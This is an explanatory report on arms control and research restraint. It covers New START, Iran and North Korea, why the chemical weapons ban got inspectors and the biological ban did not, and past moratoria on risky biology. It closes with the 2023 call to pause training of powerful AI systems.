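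New START was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement, and President Trump turned the offer down (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all.

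The American government wants a broader agreement that includes China. China has resisted a three-way treaty, partly because its arsenal is much smaller (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Equal limits would either let China build up or require the United States and Russia to make very deep cuts, while unequal limits would keep China's arsenal the smallest of the three. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said arms control talks with the United States should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

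On 19 November the three presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but far from sufficient. The same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

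### Iran and North Korea

Iran belongs to the NPT, but inspectors no longer know where its most dangerous material is. In a 2015 deal, it accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium close to weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites since. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, starting a war that lasted until June.

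The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the first bombing began. It now does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency inspected only one site in Iran in the latest quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power station. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, but they ended the checks that would have revealed whether it was rebuilding in secret.

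The penalties have also weakened. When the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The board reported Iran again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. This time Russia and China voted against. Both can veto council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers it unlikely.

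Iran's president has said that his country will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Trump said in November that the United States does not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Some Iranian members of parliament submitted a bill in September to leave the NPT, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Another member, quoted in Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), said that Iran would stay in on instructions from more senior officials. He thought Iran should leave only once it has a weapon.

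Inspectors caught North Korea early, but neither sanctions nor negotiations stopped it from building nuclear weapons. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in the early 1990s inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. In September 2026 its vice foreign minister told the UN that its nuclear status could never be reversed, according to Yonhap's *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). Two months later its leader, Kim Jong Un, ignored an offer from Trump to meet and called for more nuclear weapons, as NPR's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reported.

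### Control came late and on unequal terms

No government accepted a serious limit on nuclear weapons before they existed. The Partial Test Ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, the NPT 23 years after, and on-site inspection of missiles 42 years after. Several of the main advances followed a shock, such as the Cuban missile crisis, India's nuclear test or the discovery of Iraq's programme. Robichaud finds this history somewhat encouraging because it means weak early rules can grow into strong ones. Baker found that each of the strongest inspection systems replaced a weaker one. But this history is reassuring only if countries have as much time to act on AI and can recover from the shocks.

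Control also depended on unequal rights. The superpowers could agree on the NPT because it restricted other countries and let them keep their own weapons. A treaty that treated everyone equally would have required them to disarm, which they had failed to agree on in 1946. Because of this inequality, India never joined, and many non-nuclear members still complain that the five recognized nuclear states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament.

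The superpowers agreed to roughly those limits that each side could check. They banned the tests they could detect from abroad, limited launchers when satellites could count them, and began to count warheads on individual missiles once inspectors could visit. OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Robichaud replied in Asterisk that the agency can do its job because governments agree on which nuclear activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, and that they had no such agreement about AI.

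## Why did the chemical weapons ban get inspectors and the biological weapons ban not?

The nuclear powers mostly agreed to limits they could check, but governments accepted a complete ban on biological weapons with no way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, also bans an entire class of weapons, but it has inspectors who can visit any member country. Both treaties cover dual-use technology, since a plant that makes vaccines or pesticides has much of the equipment a weapons maker would want. Many of the same governments negotiated both treaties, so they are useful to compare.

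### A ban that seemed to cost little

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He hoped the example would "contribute to an atmosphere of peace and understanding between nations" (quoted in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a 2026 post on the disarmament blog The Trench).

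The American armed forces lost little by giving up biological weapons. These weapons take days to disable soldiers, their effects vary unpredictably with the weather, and an outbreak can spread back to the attacker. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It had good reason to want nobody to have biological weapons, since they might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons for retaliation.

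Britain suggested a separate biological treaty in 1968, while admitting that verification was not technically possible at the time. The Soviet Union first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. It also opposed having foreign inspectors on its territory, so demanding inspections would probably have prevented a treaty.

This is roughly what the assurance game predicts. A state that considers a weapon nearly useless loses little if its rival secretly keeps it, so it can give up its own without much trust. But this holds only if the rival also considers the weapon useless.

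Members of the BWC promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, so whether a stock breaks the treaty often depends on what its owner intends. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

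### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Within about two years of signing, it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat made some medicines, but its main purpose was to develop weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it had more than 30,000 employees at about 40 sites. The armed forces also had their own laboratories.

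In April 1979, anthrax escaped from one of these military laboratories, in Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and said so publicly in 1980, but they had no right to inspect the site. Some independent experts found the Soviet account plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the American government to give up biological weapons. Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

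Defectors exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts hid a good deal, but the experts saw equipment that did not fit the official explanations and concluded that the Soviet Union had a weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

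*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of past treaties, attributes the BWC's failure to detect all this to its lack of verification and its reliance on countries' reports about themselves. Inspections might also have calmed Soviet fears of a secret American programme. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, found no programme, and resigned from Biopreparat soon afterwards. An earlier tour might not have changed the minds of Soviet leaders who wanted the weapons anyway, but it would have removed one of their justifications.

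### How the chemical inspections work

Armies took chemical weapons more seriously. They had used them on a huge scale in the First World War, and in the 1980s Iraq used them against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens. The United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tonnes, and neither would destroy its stock without a way to check that the other was doing the same. Gorbachev removed the main obstacle in 1987 by accepting short-notice inspections. American negotiators, wanting to protect secret sites at home, then scaled back some of their own demands for inspections, as they had with the missile treaty of the same year.

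The CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The OPCW's checks begin with declarations by member states. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. It also reports civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

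Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. They watched countries destroy their weapons, often staying at the site until the work was finished. They also make routine visits to civilian plants to check that each company is making what it declared and has not diverted anything. They make about 240 of these visits in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 plants can be inspected. That averages out to about one visit per plant every 20 years, although the OPCW visits riskier plants more often.

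A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected country gets about 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, has no right to refuse, and must let the team into the site within four and a half days. The OPCW's executive council can block the request as frivolous or abusive only by a three-quarters vote. No member seems ever to have demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear a retaliatory request or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The power deters cheating less if countries don't expect others to use it.

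The treaty protects commercial and military secrets through "managed access". A plant manager can cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers that have nothing to do with the treaty, as long as the country makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical.

### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

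The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade group behind Responsible Care, lobbied the US Senate to approve the CWC. Its members made their money from products other than chemical weapons, and after Bhopal they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They had also taken part in trial inspections and advised on the confidentiality rules, so by the time the treaty was ready they knew roughly what an inspection would cost them.

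They also had a more direct reason, because the CWC restricts trade in some of the listed chemicals with countries that stay out. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

Even so, Congress weakened the inspections in the United States. It barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country, and it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, though the treaty does not permit such refusals.

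### The biological protocol of 2001

The discovery of the Soviet programme persuaded many governments that the BWC needed inspectors too. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol modelled partly on the CWC. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants and other facilities. A new organisation would have made short visits to some of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

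In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no redrafting would help. It argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, because a country could hide a small weapons programme inside a legitimate laboratory. It also argued that visits would expose trade secrets and weaknesses in American biodefence. Less than two months later, The New York Times described secret American biodefence projects that tested how an enemy might make and use biological weapons. The government considered the projects legal, but it would have had trouble explaining them to foreign inspectors.

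American drug companies had opposed routine visits for years, though their trade association was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions. They had more to lose from visits than chemical companies did. An inspector can test for a listed nerve agent without learning anything about a plant's other products, but a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could take away on a swab. Drug companies also had less to gain from the protocol, because companies in countries that stayed outside it faced no threat of trade restrictions.

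Supporters replied that visits could be useful without proving a country innocent. A country that cheated would have to lie in a formal declaration and keep the lie consistent with what visitors saw. Britain and other countries had run trial visits and concluded that managed access could protect companies' secrets.

Inspections in the 1990s partly support both sides. The experts who visited the Soviet sites in 1991 recognised a weapons programme despite the concealment, but a defector had told them where to look. In Iraq, UN inspectors found that the government had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. Those inspectors had much greater powers than the protocol would have provided, because Iraq had just lost a war. The American government was probably right that the protocol would have missed a small,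 careful programme, but inspections under it would have had a better chance of detecting one as large as Biopreparat.

The BWC's members decide by consensus, so the United States' refusal was enough to stop the negotiations. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that some delegates wanted to continue without the United States. Other countries never had to show whether they would have signed, and Russia, China and Iran had serious objections of their own.

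### Twenty-five years later

Since 2001, BWC members have mostly relied on voluntary reports about their laboratories and outbreaks, which only about half submit in a typical year. In 2022 they set up a working group to look at verification again, along with six other subjects, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. The group had used 50 of those days by its February 2026 session. CBW Events (2026) almost titled its report on that session "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop".

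The proposals are modest. A draft from December 2025 would have set up another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. By the end of the December session, members had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft, and the revised version was four pages longer. The UN's disarmament office reported that the annual meeting that followed could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure (UNODA, 2025).

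The United States is no longer the main obstacle in these accounts. CBW Events (2025) describes Iran as having used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the last two review conferences, and Russia as using procedural objections to block substantive discussion. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". But The Trench reports that no document explained the idea, and that American officials hardly mentioned verification at an event they held about it in Geneva that December. A senior official listed uses for AI such as helping countries fill in their voluntary reports and screening DNA orders.

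NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group made progress in August on a body to follow scientific developments, but that members still disagreed sharply about controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. The group then had five days of negotiation left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027. In a video message to the group on 7 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated that the convention had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

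### What inspectors achieved, and what they could not

On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, which was also the last declared chemical weapon in the world. OPCW inspectors had seen 72,304.34 tonnes destroyed since 1997 (OPCW, 2023). Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of it. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012, but because inspectors were present, other members could tell whether a country was being slow or dishonest. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

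Countries may not declare all their chemical weapons, as Syria's case suggests. Syria joined the ban in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it over a sarin attack near Damascus that had killed hundreds of people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared weapons at 26 sites, and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Newsday (2026) reports that the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100 sites.

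The attacks also continued. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation name the attackers. In 2020 its investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

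In April 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the organisation, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a penalty, and it did Assad little harm. The United States had bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, but individual governments made those decisions outside the treaty.

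Inspectors got full cooperation only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, where dozens of chemical bombs and rockets turned up. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights once it had completed a list of measures (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). But the executive council restored them on 9 July 2026, when the destruction of the newly found weapons had barely begun. It cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). Rewarding a cooperative government early seems sensible, and Reuters (2026) called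 the suspension largely symbolic.

Russia has been harder to deal with. Britain accused it of using Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had used it. It also found a nerve agent from the same family in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who fell ill in 2020. The United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all of this.

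Western countries have responded with expulsions and sanctions. In July 2026 Britain added seven Russian scientists and two laboratories to its sanctions list over the Skripal attack and a chemical believed to have killed Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)). Russia also failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council in 2023. Digital Journal reported that the treaty's five-yearly review that year ended without an agreed document, the second in a row to do so, because Western countries were divided from Russia and Syria. The inspectors' findings made denials less believable, but inspectors cannot force a powerful country to stop using chemical weapons.

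### Which differences mattered?

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Inspections | None | Routine and challenge inspections |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |
| How members decide | By consensus | By consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails |
| Largest known violation | The Soviet programme | Syria's attacks and hidden stocks |
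| How the evidence emerged | Mainly through defectors | Mainly through OPCW investigations |

Timing explains part of the contrast. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors under either treaty, and by 1993 the Cold War was over. But timing can't explain why negotiators failed to agree on inspections for the biological weapons ban in 2001, when they had a working model in the CWC.

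Surprisingly, states were careless about checking compliance with the biological weapons ban because they doubted the weapons' military value. Chemical arsenals were large, so states demanded proof that others were complying with the chemical ban. By the 1990s the superpowers had little need for these arsenals and were willing to give them up and pay for inspections.

Weapons work is easier to tell apart from peaceful work in chemistry than in biology, though still not easy. A chemical arsenal that matters in war weighs many tonnes, and some of its ingredients have few other uses in bulk. A biological programme can start from a tiny sample and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant, and its staff can destroy the evidence quickly. This made biological inspections less useful to governments, and the inspections also risked exposing companies' secrets. Chlorine is an exception among chemicals.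 It has so many ordinary uses that the treaty does not list it, and Syria used it as a weapon repeatedly.

Industry support probably mattered most in the United States, where the Senate has to approve treaties. Its effect is hard to separate from the other differences, because chemical companies supported inspections partly for the same reasons that inspections were workable. The trade restrictions, which negotiators deliberately put in the treaty, were a separate cause. A biological protocol with a similar penalty for staying out might have won over some companies, but it would not have settled the government's worries about biodefence.

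The BWC still achieved something without inspectors. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973, and almost every country has since joined the treaty. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons or a right to them, whereas most of the nine countries with nuclear weapons openly say they have them. The treaty also requires its members to ban biological weapons in their own law, so in many countries a scientist who helps to make one can go to prison. Guterres credits the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. Much of that record may be due to the weapons' poor military value, and the Soviet Union broke the ban for two decades. But it had to do so in secret, and when defectors exposed the programme, the BWC gave other governments legal grounds to demand that it stop.

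## When have scientists stopped or slowed dangerous research?

The Biological Weapons Convention allows peaceful research on dangerous organisms but doesn't specify which experiments are too risky to do. Biologists have decided this themselves several times since 1974, usually before any law required them to. They held back most reliably when they lost little by waiting, or when their funders agreed with them.

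### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues. Two years later, researchers reported a much easier way to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and many laboratories could now make organisms that nobody had studied.

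In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. The committee could not punish anyone who refused. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) found that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although some disagreed with it. The committee had kept its list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it.

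In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the scientists voted on the last morning that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over". The pause had lasted about seven months. Only four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for the moratorium but now wanted to end it without such strict rules.

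The scientists also had selfish reasons to agree on rules. The evening before the vote, a law professor told them how courts might hold them liable if their research hurt someone, and Grace reports that this frightened them. Many also hoped to write the rules before a legislature did.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines matched the precautions to the type of experiment. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withdraw funding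 from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Companies didn't have to follow them, but according to Grace they did so more rigorously than most universities.

NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, after scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. It loosened the rules further over the following decades, and in August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

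The danger turned out to be slight, so Asilomar can't show whether scientists would have given up a promising field for good. Grace doubts they would have if they had only suspected a moderate risk. Many of them wanted to get back to work, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. Scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous.

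Critics have complained since 1975 that the people who stood to gain from the research set its rules. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the Asilomar conference a letter asking it to extend the moratorium until the public could take part in the decision. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later imposed its own temporary ban and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy says the conference's reputation as a model of self-regulation may have made scientists worse at listening to public concerns.

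The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that one working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The final statement said only that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available. Berg later argued that military misuse was still far off, whereas the risk from laboratories was immediate. But the Soviet Union had already begun to use recombinant DNA in its secret weapons programme. A statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped a government that was about to violate a treaty it had signed. So the moratorium's perfect record covers only laboratories whose work other scientists could see.

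### Research that makes viruses more transmissible

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. Supporters of such work, often called gain-of-function research, said it would help countries recognise dangerous strains early. Opponents feared that an accident could start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause so that governments and the public could discuss the work.

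The pause lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013 because they thought they had explained the benefits and because several countries had settled their safety conditions. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet done so, including the United States, to keep waiting. No signatory seems to have broken the pause, though none had agreed to give up the work permanently.

The US government imposed the next pause itself. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, it stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful or transmissible. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily, though the National Institutes of Health later exempted some projects. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.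 The pause applied only to research funded by the US government, so laboratories with other funding could continue.

A stricter American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments but that the White House missed its deadline.

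The U.S. government issued its new policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and seriously harm society. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Researchers who fail to report that their work has become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until NIH puts detailed rules in place (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The government would need a new law to stop privately funded research.

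Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP News that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that helps detect and treat disease. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will leave researchers unsure what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

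### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. It became much more practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory, so most of them had to give up little work to follow the norm.

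In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none had warned the public. Without inspectors, a norm against such research depends on people who know about violations to speak up.

Other scientists condemned He, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China then made it a crime, from 2021, to implant an edited embryo. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has left prison and returned to gene-editing research without government support. BioEdge reported that a Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, planned to be the second to produce edited babies. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature in 2019, and he does not seem to have gone ahead.

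The norm against heritable genome editing has therefore survived its one known breach, partly because of legal bans. Flinn (2025), in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*, reports that the United States, much of Europe and many other countries ban the practice. The United States does so indirectly, through a federal law that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*.

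Some companies want to change this. Undark (2026) named three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies, although one of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Manhattan Genomics had argued that an American ban would "simply push" the research to countries with less oversight. Yet an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, joined two scientific societies in 2025 to call for a ten-year moratorium. Its members mostly develop treatments whose genetic changes patients don't pass on to their children, so a scandal over edited babies could hurt them more than a new market would help them.

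As embryo editing improves, safety becomes a weaker reason to wait. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, the biologist Knoepfler (June 2026) praised new embryo research at Columbia University but still called for a temporary moratorium. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) oppose using the technique for at least ten years, partly because they see little medical need for it and fear a return to eugenics. People disagree more about medical need and eugenics than about whether a procedure is safe, so the norm may become harder to defend.

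### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that the ability to do so is at least a decade away.

Immune systems evolved to recognise natural bacteria, as did the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might evade all of them and spread through people, animals and plants. Most existing antibiotics would not work against it. Even if scientists developed new drugs for people, there would probably be no way to protect every other species at risk.

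In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support such work. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

Most researchers in the field gave up much less. They can still make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as longer-lasting drugs, because chemists can produce these without mirror bacteria. WHO sees few other benefits from the bacteria. Participants at a 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary made a similar appeal. Grace found no sign that the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had planned for dangers 15 or more years away, so mirror bacteria are a rare case of researchers objecting long before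 anyone could cause the harm.

Funders and governments have responded unevenly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, while a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 went further than the British guidance by barring federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that scientists and funders make voluntary commitments first, to prepare the way for stronger government action.

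It is harder to agree on where research should stop. WHO notes that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. But a mirror ribosome could also help to make drugs, so stopping there would mean giving up more benefits. In March 2026 a UN scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the parts. If that continues, the last step could become fairly easy even if everyone keeps their promises.

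### What made it easier to stop?

| Field | Experts able to do the work | Main source of money | Commercial reward | National rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few | Public | Small at first, later very large | Little in open research |
| More transmissible viruses, 2012 | Few | Public | Small | Little |
| Heritable genome editing, 2018 | Many | Public and private | Possibly large | Some |
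| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Very few | Mostly public | Small | Little so far |
| Frontier AI | Few companies, thousands of staff | Private | Very large | Intense |

In a small field, most experts know who could do a forbidden experiment, and anyone who does it risks losing colleagues' respect. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that consensus was easier to reach in 1975 because the field was small and competition was less intense. He Jiankui's case is consistent with this, since far more people could edit an embryo by 2018 than could join two pieces of DNA in 1974.

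Public funding let governments turn requests for restraint into funding conditions, which applied even to scientists who disagreed. Those conditions don't fully explain the restraint, because scientists observed the 1974 moratorium before NIH had any rules. Commercial rewards usually discourage restraint, and Berg thought the Asilomar model would fail where people had strong economic interests. These cases provide the least evidence about national rivalry, because they involved little of it apart from the Soviet weapons programme.

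AI research meets only the first of the four conditions, and only in part. Few companies can train a frontier model, but the researchers who understand the risks don't usually decide whether to train one. Berg and the flu scientists ran their own laboratories and could stop work themselves. An AI researcher who refuses to train a model can be replaced, which may be one reason the employees' statement of July 2026 appealed to the government. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that rules like those for genetic engineering might suit dangerous AI that is widely accessible, while rules like those for nuclear technology might suit dangerous AI that takes large resources to build.

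### The six-month pause that AI companies ignored

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter cited heritable genome editing and gain-of-function research as examples of technologies that society had paused. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

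No government intervened, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he founded xAI. In April, Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

The proposed limit would have hurt OpenAI, the leader, most. The company would have had to stop at GPT-4 while its rivals caught up, and it had just received a large investment from Microsoft to build on its lead. Nobody could check whether a company was secretly training a larger model, and no public funder could cut off funding to companies that continued. Opponents also argued that a pause would help China.

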